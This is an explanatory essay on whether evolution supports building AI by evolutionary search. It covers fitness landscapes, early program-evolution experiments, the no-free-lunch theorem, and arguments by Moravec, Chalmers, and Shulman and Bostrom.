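# Evolution as an optimisation analogy for building AI: what it supports, and why critics say it does not make the problem tractable

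## What it means to treat evolution as a search process

Biological evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. Since Alan Turing raised the idea in 1948, some computer scientists and philosophers have taken this as evidence that people can build intelligent machines. Others have used it as a model for building them, in which a computer generates candidate programs, scores them, keeps the better ones, changes those slightly and repeats. Critics answer that calling this process evolution does not shorten the search, because the computer still has to find an intelligent program among an enormous number that are not intelligent.

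### From organisms to candidates

Charles Darwin's account of natural selection starts from the fact that populations would keep growing if nothing checked them. Food runs short, predators and disease kill, and only some organisms reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry repeats Darwin's example of wolves, in which those with longer legs catch more prey and so leave more offspring, which also have long legs. Many rounds of selection, each adding a small improvement, can turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye.

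Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and how many offspring they leave (selection), and parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect (inheritance). None of the conditions requires genes, or even living things. Lewontin's simplest case is a test tube in which RNA molecules copy themselves with occasional errors. When experimenters added a substance that slows copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, so the mutant took over. Philosophers have since found problem cases, such as populations that meet all three conditions but don't change because selection keeps them in equilibrium. But the conditions are general enough that people can apply the idea to computers.

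Evolutionary search keeps a set of candidates, varies them, scores them and lets the better ones produce the next candidates. Candidates correspond to organisms, and small random changes to mutations. Copying corresponds to inheritance, since a new candidate keeps most of what its parent had. The rule that scores each candidate is called the fitness function. In biology this is reproductive success, which nobody chose, but in a computer somebody has to write it. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, contrasts the approach with ordinary engineering, where people construct a solution from first principles.

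The search space is the set of all candidates a search could in principle reach. The fitness landscape is that space together with each candidate's score and the small changes that lead from one candidate to another. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the image in 1932. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, quotes Wright's description of genotypes packed side by side, each surrounded by those that differ from it in one gene. High scores are peaks and low scores are valleys. A search that never goes downhill can get stuck on a low peak, because it would have to cross a valley to reach a higher one.

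Developers train most present-day AI systems by gradient descent, which computes how the error depends on every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the system) and moves all of them in the direction that reduces it. Evolutionary search makes a change without this calculation and then measures how the score changed. One process can also run inside the other. Evolution shaped brains over many generations, and each brain then learned within a single life. In such an arrangement, the outer loop changes a learning system's design, and the inner loop is the learning or behaviour of the resulting system.

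### A hidden string of 100 bits

Suppose someone has written down a string of 100 zeros and ones, and a program has to find it. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so a program that guesses blindly needs about 10^30 tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

Now give the program a score, namely the number of bits it has right. It starts from a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeps the change unless the score drops. This is about the simplest evolutionary search there is, with a population of one. A random start has around 50 bits wrong. At that point half of all possible flips repair a bit, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. With 25 bits wrong an improvement takes four tries. With one bit wrong the program has to hit exactly that bit out of 100, which takes 100 tries. In general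 the wait is 100/k tries when k bits are wrong, and adding up the waits from 50 wrong bits down to the last one gives

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450.

Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, proved that a fully random start, where the number of wrong bits varies around 50, lowers the expected number of tries by only about 0.5. Their proof also covers any other score that rises whenever a wrong bit becomes right, so the expected number stays at 450 even if some bits count for far more than others.

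Now the same program runs with a different score, which is one for the right string and zero for every other string. Until the program finds the right string, no flip lowers the score, so it keeps every flip and wanders at random. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, derived the exact expected time for this kind of score. For 100 bits, their formula gives about 1.3 × 10^30 tries, roughly one per cent more than blind guessing, because the program keeps stepping back onto strings it has already tried. Even if every string with at most ten wrong bits gets a one, the formula gives nearly 10^17 tries. With the score that counts correct bits, the same program gets from 50 wrong bits to ten in about 157 tries.

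A score can also steer the search away from the answer. If the right string scores 101 points and every other string scores one point for each wrong bit, the program will almost always climb to the string with all 100 bits wrong. It will stay there because flipping any single bit lowers the score by one point.

The program varies, copies and selects in the same way in all of these cases. The number of tries fell from 10^30 to 450 because of the landscape, in which partial success earned a higher score and single flips were enough to raise it. Both the version that takes 450 tries and the version that takes trillions of years can be called evolution.

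Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a method can solve it with resources that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem (its square, say, or its cube). With the counting score, going from 100 bits to 200 raises the number of tries from 450 to about 1,040. With the all-or-nothing score, each additional bit doubles the number of tries, which therefore grows faster than any polynomial. People also use "tractable" loosely to mean solvable with the resources available, but a problem that is tractable in the formal sense may still need far more resources than anyone has. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so many of the cases that come up in practice can still be easy.

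### What "evolve it" leaves open

In the example, whoever wrote the score that counts correct bits already knew the string. Critics focus on this prior knowledge. In its simplest form, their objection is that "evolve an intelligent program" means "find the program with the highest score", which leaves nearly everything unspecified: which programs the search may consider, what earns a program a higher score, whether small changes to a program change its score only slightly or almost any change breaks it, and how many programs it is feasible to test. According to this relocation objection, appealing to evolution moves the difficulty of producing intelligence to another level without removing it. Theorists have also developed the objection into formal results.

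Researchers who use evolutionary search concede much of this. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a sympathetic review of the field, Eiben and Smith write that a designer must first supply a data structure that can represent candidates, a measure of their quality, and rules for selecting and varying them. Even then, there are "no guarantees" that the search will be effective or efficient. They expect it to improve its candidates as long as similar candidates have similar fitness, which is a condition on the fitness landscape. They conclude from the No Free Lunch theorem that no method is a super solver for all problems, and they repeat a saying from the field that an evolutionary algorithm is the second-best solver for any problem. The best is often a solver that somebody built by hand for that particular problem, though building it may take years.

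The method works where engineers can specify the details, including how to score each candidate. Eiben and Smith describe an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, for which an evolutionary program generated and tested thousands of designs, many with shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. NASA built one and flew it. Engineers know how to measure whether an antenna does its job, and a mediocre antenna scores higher than a useless one. A score for general intelligence is harder to write. A test demanding enough to certify human-level intelligence would give zero to nearly every program in the search space, so it would again be an all-or-nothing score. A useful score would have to give credit to barely intelligent programs, and specifically to those that small changes could improve.

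Defenders of the analogy can point out that at least one fitness landscape is climbable, because a chain of organisms, each able to survive and reproduce, leads from single cells to people. How much this helps their case depends on what they want to conclude from it.

### Three claims that the analogy has to support

The weakest conclusion to draw from evolution is that intelligence can arise from a physical process. This follows from two premises, that humans are intelligent and that evolution, a physical process, produced them. It does not depend on the shape of the fitness landscape or the size of the search budget.

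Feasibility is the stronger claim that engineers can produce intelligence with resources they will have. The existence of human beings does not establish this unless we also assume that a machine can reproduce whatever makes brains intelligent, and that the work fits within some future budget. Researchers state such budgets in two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations, while FLOPS is the number of operations per second, so a machine that runs at 10^18 FLOPS for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

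An argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced intelligence must also assume that evolution's success was not a fluke. That assumption is hard to check because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to examine the evidence. If intelligent life appeared on one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so they could infer very little from their existence about how hard the process was.

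The third claim, about method, is that evolutionary search is a good way to build intelligence. It rests on the premises about machines and budgets, plus two more. Engineers must be able to supply a search space, a score and a set of small changes that together let a search improve step by step. The search must also compare well with alternatives, such as gradient descent or design by hand, on the same budget. Feasibility does not depend on these two premises. If engineers reached human-level intelligence by gradient descent alone, the second claim would be true, but this would not support the third.

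The relocation objection therefore most weakens the claim that evolution provides a method for building AI. It also weakens any argument for feasibility that relies on rerunning evolution on a computer, but it does not affect the claim that building AI is possible.

### Whether natural selection optimises anything

Treating evolution as a search process borrows from biology the picture of a population climbing towards higher fitness, which biologists dispute. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch reports that evolutionary ecologists routinely assume selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that this assumption can be justified.

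Some critics question how much of evolution is due to selection. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, attacked what they called a faith in selection "as an optimizing agent". Some traits spread by drift, or random change in a finite population, and others are by-products of traits that selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* entry also describes the neutral theory, according to which selection plays little or no role in determining the variation in DNA and protein sequences within natural populations.

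A second doubt applies even where selection is the only force at work. An organism's fitness often depends on what its competitors are like, and Lewontin thought that this "may even be the rule". In a forest, for example, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so height spreads. Eventually every tree spends resources on a long trunk, but the forest as a whole catches no more sun than before. Birch reports that this kind of selection can lower a population's average fitness and even leave it at a minimum. Interactions between genes can cause similar problems without any competition, because a gene that helped a parent may do harm when combined with the other genes its offspring inherits. *Frequency dependence 3.0*, a paper on fitness that depends on the make-up of the population, concludes that realistic models in which evolution optimises some quantity are the exception.

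*The purpose of adaptation* defends the view that selection leads organisms to look as if they were built to maximise their fitness, even if they never fully manage it. It bases this argument on a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Birch accepts that the theorem is correct but denies that it supports this conclusion. Fisher proved that selection would never lower average fitness if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed fixed while selection changed how common the genes were. In real populations those effects usually shift too, so average fitness can fall.

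An engineer who fixes the scoring rule in advance avoids most of these difficulties, because a candidate's score then does not depend on the other candidates. But such a search lacks the rivals found in biological evolution, whose own improvement kept changing what it took to survive.

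## Early attempts to evolve intelligent programs, and why they stalled

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1948) distinguished three kinds of search in *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A person working on a problem carries out an intellectual search, and a community carries out a cultural one as its members learn from each other. The third kind is evolution, which searches for combinations of genes, with survival as the criterion. Turing thought evolution's success gave some support to the idea that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. He did not explain how to evolve a machine, and the report was not published in his lifetime.

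Turing came closer to a method in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that a machine could play well with about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage, if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

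Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so would be easy to imitate in a program. Since nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Education would thus be an inner loop within an outer loop of revising the machine. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

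Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than nature. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer can often judge it sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

Both advantages come from the experimenter's understanding of the machine, so the proposal relies on a designer who knows roughly what is wrong. Turing did not estimate how many child machines it would take. Each one must be educated before anyone can judge it, and he assumed this would take about as much work as educating a human child. The search for the hidden string of 100 bits took 450 tries even with a very helpful score, and educating 450 child machines would take a laboratory a long time.

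Turing also saw that a learner gets little information from a score alone. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted to add other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

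### Friedberg's learning machine

A few years later Richard Friedberg tried to improve programs without an experimenter to diagnose their faults. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) described him as a second-year medical student who had run his tests the previous summer at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He wanted machines that could do things without anyone telling them precisely how. On an IBM 704 he simulated a computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner".

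In the journal article that followed, Friedberg proposed trying many programs and choosing, for each location in the program, the instruction most often associated with success. Most of the readily available figures for the experiment come from a critic, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. He wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the programs were 64 instructions long and that a typical task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in an assigned place. Each time a program succeeded, the machine made that program's instructions more likely to appear in later ones.

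This procedure varies programs, tests them and retains what worked, but it gives credit to single instructions, whereas later evolutionary methods score a candidate as a whole. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but Minsky reported that it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have, where pure chance means writing 64 random instructions, testing them, and starting afresh after every failure.

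Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he wasn't satisfied with how the machine had reached its successes. He compared his progress to the progress towards radio made by the first person who noticed paper sticking to a comb. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) called his technique far from a feasible way to program a computer.

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed how the machine generated programs and assigned credit, and in some runs they started it with a few useful instructions. By Minsky's account, the system then performed only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and colleagues compared machines that graded instructions with machines that did not, and concluded that grading can help. Minsky thought instead that each improvement had merely made the search take larger steps, and so behave more like random guessing, which was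 the better method here. He would not credit the learning mechanism until the results were better than chance.

The two sides used different baselines. A machine that grades its instructions can do better than the same machine without grading and still do worse than random guessing. Random guessing is the more relevant baseline for judging whether such a search is a good way to find programs. The second paper's clearest success came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, but Minsky noted that this demonstration did not use the grading mechanism.

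### Minsky's objection

A search that changes a program one instruction at a time can do worse than chance because it can test what is effectively the same program over and over. Many changes to a single instruction leave the output exactly as it was, for instance because the program never reaches that instruction. A useless score alone should leave the search no worse than a random walk, which needed only about one per cent more tries than blind guessing in the all-or-nothing version of the hidden-string problem, where every flip produced a different string.

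On many difficult problems, a small change to a candidate either makes no difference to its performance or makes a very large one, so the landscape consists mostly of plateaus. Minsky called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. He thought that on really difficult problems, hill-climbing usually has trouble finding any significant peak at all, whereas people often supposed that its main trouble was getting stuck on low ones. With small steps the search wanders aimlessly, and steps large enough to leave the plateau are too large for hill-climbing to work.

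He accepted that hill-climbing can work where the score changes smoothly, because the number of samples needed to find the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities. But he stressed that being able to tell which of two candidates is better does not, by itself, improve on testing every candidate. The search also needs a way to pick new candidates that resemble the good ones in a relevant respect, and engineers have to work out which resemblances are relevant for each kind of problem.

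Minsky's second explanation was the difficulty of assigning credit. A program works because groups of instructions work together, so rewarding each instruction separately gives the machine very little information. The same difficulty arises in chess, where a win or a loss is the only feedback on a long series of decisions. Minsky proposed rewarding the solution of subproblems and giving the machine a graded sequence of tasks, each solvable by simple combinations of methods it had already found. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced abilities at the outset or to explore on a "fantastic" scale, found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution. He suspected that even evolution had needed special genetic mechanisms that keep useful groups of genes together.

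Friedberg's experiment is weak evidence against evolutionary search in general, because it used one unusual way of assigning credit and a very small computer. Minsky's argument about plateaus applies more broadly, to any method that makes small changes to ordinary computer code, including methods that score the program as a whole.

### Four methods that score whole candidates

From the 1960s onwards, researchers developed several methods for evolving programs. The engineer Lawrence Fogel aimed at intelligence from the start. He held that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's surroundings, so he evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each machine had a few internal states and a table that gave an output symbol and the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. A mutation added or removed a state, or changed an entry in the table.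 Machines that predicted better survived.

In *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966), Fogel, Owens and Walsh described evolving machines to predict which whole numbers are prime. The search penalised large machines and produced one with a single state that always predicted "not prime". Only 168 of the first 1,000 whole numbers are prime, so this machine is right 83 per cent of the time over that range. It scored well without capturing anything about primes, and the researchers had to give more credit for correctly predicting a prime to get a more interesting result.

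In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then students in Berlin, put a plate made of hinged strips into a wind tunnel to find the shape with the least drag. The plate had five hinges with 51 positions each, which allowed about 345 million shapes. They made small random changes to the angles, measured the drag and kept the better shape. Within a few hundred trials, the plate went from a zigzag to the correct, nearly flat shape. Schwefel later used the same approach on a nozzle and got an irregular shape that worked better than the conventional one.

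Their method, the evolution strategy, varies a list of numbers by random amounts and also adjusts the typical size of the changes. Under Rechenberg's rule, the steps grow if more than one change in five is an improvement and shrink if fewer are. The rule works because drag varies fairly smoothly with the angles, so smaller steps do eventually find an improvement. On one of Minsky's plateaus, shrinking the steps would only make matters worse. (Researchers have used modern evolution strategies to train neural networks since 2017.)

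John Holland, at the University of Michigan, put the emphasis on recombination. His genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, usually of zeros and ones, and lets the higher-scoring ones produce more offspring. To make an offspring, it cuts two parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Holland wanted to know what happens to patterns that many strings share, such as "1 in the third place and 0 in the fourth". If m strings in the population have a certain pattern, and their average score is f while the average for the whole population is F, then the expected number in the next generation is at least

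m × (f / F) × (1 − the chance that cutting or mutation destroys the pattern).

Short patterns with above-average scores therefore tend to spread, because recombination seldom splits them. Holland hoped that recombination would then assemble them into complete solutions. But the formula covers only one generation at a time, and it does not imply that two good patterns are still good when combined. *Evolving hard problems*, a later paper on generating artificial genetics data, leaves out recombination because it was unclear what the building blocks of the problem would be.

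Recombination may not help even where the building blocks are obvious. In 1993, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested a genetic algorithm on a problem they had designed to suit it, a 64-bit string divided into eight blocks, with credit only for blocks that were entirely correct. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average, while the bit-flipping program from the hidden-string example needed about 6,200. One reason was that when a string with a correct block spread through the population, so did the wrong bits elsewhere in that string.

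John Koza returned to Friedberg's goal of producing programs. In genetic programming, which he developed from the late 1980s, each candidate is a tree whose branches are smaller expressions. The formula x × x + 3, for example, has a branch for x × x and a branch for 3. Recombination swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. If every function accepts any other function's output, the offspring will always run, which avoids one common way that random changes break code. Koza admitted that anyone who has debugged a program would understandably doubt that this process could produce a useful one.

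Genetic programming did produce useful designs, many of them for electronic circuits. In 2010 Koza counted 76 results that he considered competitive with human work. One run of almost 29 days on a 1,000-node computer produced two inventions that he described as patentable. Like NASA's antenna, a circuit is easy to score, because a simulator can measure how far its output is from the desired one. Koza found that the results grew more intricate as computers became faster.

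Evolutionary methods also did well on other problems with a graded score. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* lists steering finless rockets and repairing software bugs among the tasks on which they rival human designers, but adds that the solutions tend to be limited in complexity. This limit was most obvious in programming. In a 2009 review of genetic programming, Woodward and Bai found that a small fraction of the papers dealt with programs that can both repeat steps and use memory, as nearly all practical software does. The evolved programs they found had at most two nested loops. None of the four methods produced anything close to general intelligence.

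### The no-free-lunch theorem

By the 1990s researchers had many such methods, and some hoped to find one that was best for problems in general. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, in a precise sense, there is no such method. They considered a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. An objective function f assigns a score to every candidate. A search method a looks at the candidates tested so far, along with their scores, and chooses one that it has not yet tested. After m tests it has seen a sequence of m scores, which we can call d. The theorem is that for any two methods a₁ and a₂, any m and any sequence d,

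Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function f from X to Y. If every objective function counts equally, the two methods are equally likely to see any given sequence of scores. They therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the scores they have seen, such as the best score after m tests.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which allows eight objective functions. If a method tests A and gets 0, four functions remain possible. B scores 1 in two of these, and so does C, so the result for A doesn't help the method choose which candidate to test next. Whatever order a method uses, it finds its first 1 on the first test for four of the eight functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and in the remaining function every candidate scores 0.

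A method that beats random guessing on some functions must therefore do worse on others, and the gains and losses cancel exactly over the whole set. The bit-flipping program beat random guessing when the score rewarded correct bits and did worse when it rewarded wrong ones. If some functions are more likely to come up than others, a method's expected performance is the average of its performance on each function, weighted by that function's probability. Success therefore depends on how well the method suits the problems it is used on, and being evolutionary is not enough to make a method good. The same is true of gradient descent and of any rule an engineer might follow in choosing what to test.

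Real problems are not an even sample of all possible functions, so the theorem does not show that evolutionary search fails on them. For strings of 100 bits and scores from 0 to 100, there are 101^(2^100) functions. For nearly all of them, the shortest description is essentially a table of about 10^30 entries, too large to write down or store. Nearly all of them also give unrelated scores to neighbouring strings. In problems such as shaping a plate or laying out a circuit, by contrast, physical laws usually give similar designs similar performance.

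Schumacher, Vose and Whitley made the condition more precise in 2001. They proved that all methods perform equally over a given set of functions if and only if the set is closed under shuffling, meaning that redistributing any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. A set that contains only functions with smooth slopes is not closed under shuffling, because shuffling destroys the slopes, so some methods can perform better than others on average over that set.

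But a problem that is simple to describe can still be hard. The all-or-nothing score takes one line to define, yet the bit-flipping program fails completely on it. Whether evolutionary search can find intelligent programs depends on the shape of the landscape of programs, which the theorem doesn't describe. Wolpert and Macready also counted only distinct candidates tested, so their result ignores how long each test takes and how often a method retests candidates.

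### Why people do not evolve software

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, looked for evidence about that landscape in the field's record. On 1 April 2016 he joked on social media that Google was laying off its programmers because evolving neural networks would write its software from then on, and a few journalists asked him for interviews. His 2018 paper "Why We Do Not Evolve Software?" tries to explain why evolutionary methods had not replaced programmers.

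He concluded from surveys and well-known results that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counts software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" rules out starting from an existing version of the program, though the search may use existing libraries. In his view, each result that the field called competitive with human work was an optimisation of a particular design.

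His most vivid example is a 2017 system by Becker and Gottschlich called AI Programmer. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. A search could instead edit those 17 characters directly, changing one at a time to a random choice from 95 printable characters and keeping every correct one. It would need about 5,600 tries, by the same arithmetic as for the hidden string. Evolving a program that prints the sentence is much harder than evolving the sentence itself, because the score applies to the output while the mutations apply to the code.

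Some of Yampolskiy's other evidence is weaker. He argues that if simulated evolution worked as evolution does in nature, scientists would leave their simulations running indefinitely, and schoolchildren would know of the most complex digital organism. Neither was true in 2018, but fame depends on more than complexity. He also suggests that most of the field's progress came from using more computation to search more of the space, much as random search would, but he ran no experiment to compare evolutionary search with random search.

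He considers ten possible explanations. He thinks it highly unlikely that thousands of researchers implemented Darwin's idea incorrectly, and says that anyone who thinks the algorithms misrepresent evolution can build a better one. He sets several other explanations aside because human programmers face the same difficulties. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a time limit deals with that. Evolved programs may be incorrect, or may satisfy the wording of a specification but not its purpose, but programs written by people may have the same faults.

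Yampolskiy treats the difficulty of writing a fitness function in the same way, although he concedes that it may be the method's Achilles heel. Scoring an operating system, for instance, might require people to try out every candidate. He replies that programmers and biological evolution both succeed under this constraint. But a programmer can read the specification and work out what a half-finished version is missing without scoring it, while an evolutionary search has only the score. Yampolskiy also rejects the idea that simulated environments are too simple, because the internet and virtual worlds are more complex than the early Earth. This argument is also doubtful, since a complicated environment helps only if its complications affect which programs survive.

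The explanation closest to Minsky's is that no path of small improvements leads to useful software. Yampolskiy accepts that this is possible but argues that it would also make the accepted account of the origin of species wrong, because animals are solutions to environmental problems just as programs are solutions to computational ones. This doesn't follow. Woodward and Bai, whom he quotes, argue that computer code is less robust than genetic code, and if they are right, small changes could lead from one working organism to another even though they usually break a program. Yampolskiy himself concludes that people do not evolve software because the space of working programs is "very large and discrete", which is hard to reconcile with his argument about the origin of species.

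He writes most about one possible explanation, a shortage of computing power. Artificial neural networks disappointed people for decades, then succeeded largely because of more data and faster computers, and the same might happen with evolutionary search. He cites estimates that repeating biological evolution on a computer would take far more computation than anyone had or could expect to have soon.

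If programs can improve gradually but each step takes a lot of computation, faster computers should bring steady progress, as Koza reported for circuits. Faster computers would help much less if the fitness landscape is mostly flat, meaning that most changes to a program don't affect its score. Each additional bit that the search has to get right by chance then doubles the work, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about ten bits. The programming results that Yampolskiy collected look more like the second case, but they come from particular languages and kinds of mutation, and a different representation might have a different landscape.

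Although Yampolskiy was pessimistic about evolving programs, he thought that evolving the structure and parameters of neural networks remained a strong possibility for creating AI. For software, he expected a generally intelligent system to come first and supply the fitness function that evolutionary search lacked. He ended by challenging the field to evolve one non-trivial program from scratch without human help. The program searches that have used language models since 2023 do not meet his conditions, because those models learned from human-written code.

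## The argument that engineers can repeat what evolution did

### Moravec and the comparison with flight

The failure to evolve software left open whether engineers could build intelligence in some other way. In his essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) argued from the history of animals that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assumed. Octopuses and vertebrates descend from something like a hydra, which had only a primitive net of nerves, yet both lines developed large brains and eyes that form images. Moravec described a film of an octopus that, after several failed attempts, pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to eat the lobster inside. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and birds rely on different brain regions for abilities that mammals get from the cortex.

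He compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly, and people overtook them within a few decades of learning to fly themselves. He also thought that a lack of engines had held flight back. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect shape, but with a strong enough engine even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the shape afterwards. He thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back in the same way.

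Moravec used vision to estimate the gap in speed between computers and the brain. The human eye handles about ten images a second, and he assumed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each. His laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million pixels, which made it about 1.6 million times slower than a person. He concluded that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

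*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputed this. It expressed doubt that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and suggested that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. It also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a slow computer should be able to interpret a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate machine vision on one picture.

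This objection is good because having a fast computer is different from knowing what to run on it. The reply also warned against copying nerve cells merely because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

Moravec kept to his view, predicting in *Mind Children* (1988) that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he calculated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. The comparison with flight has also kept its appeal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic who argues that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that engineers may have to evolve flying machines through generations of crashes. Engineers built aeroplanes without a full theory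 of birds and without evolving them in this way. But flight is only one case, and anyone who chooses it as an example already knows that the engineers succeeded.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

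Chalmers concluded that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a decision to stop or the like prevents it. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

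Chalmers noted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or enormous luck. To meet these objections, he rewrote both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, because it no longer has to cover miracles and freak events. But the first premise now includes the claim that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, which Chalmers thought plausible and didn't discuss further.

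He was cautious about the timing. Every method of building AI, including artificial evolution, had led to optimistic predictions and then disappointment. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

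### Two arguments instead of one

Two years later Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the assumption about luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, first separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. The argument from problem difficulty doesn't depend on how engineers go about building AI:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
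3. If producing it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection did in producing human intelligence. Engineers could then run an evolutionary search and expect comparable results.

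The first argument supports the conclusion that AI is feasible. The second supports the stronger conclusion that evolutionary search would be one way to build AI, though not that it would be the best way.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will solve a problem that isn't extremely difficult. The argument from problem difficulty therefore depends mostly on the claims that evolution wasn't just lucky (premise 2) and that engineers can repeat what evolution did (premise 3).

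The step from evolution to engineers can beg the question. It assumes that people can manage a problem because evolution solved it, usually on the grounds that people are clever and will find better methods than blind variation. This optimism about AI researchers needs evidence of its own, because nothing in the history of animals supports it. Somebody who doubts that researchers will find the right methods will doubt this premise for the same reason. The argument is also unnecessary for anyone optimistic enough to expect researchers to solve even problems that defeat evolution.

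Some evidence from outside biology favours the premise. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Shulman concludes that what evolution can do sets an upper bound on how hard a problem is, and that the difficulty for people should usually be well below that bound.

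But his examples show engineers doing things evolution did not do, while the premise is that engineers can repeat what evolution did. Engineers still can't build a machine that grows from a seed and repairs itself, though plants evolved to do both hundreds of millions of years ago. The most useful evidence would compare evolution and engineers on problems both have solved. AI Impacts (2020) began such a comparison with flight, measuring animals against machines to learn what to expect of artificial minds.

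### Whether evolution was lucky

The observation selection effect makes premise 2 hard to check. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the second, no such path exists, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. We can't tell which is true from our existence alone.

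Most other traits don't have this problem, because we could have found ourselves on a planet without them, but not on one without intelligence. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't.

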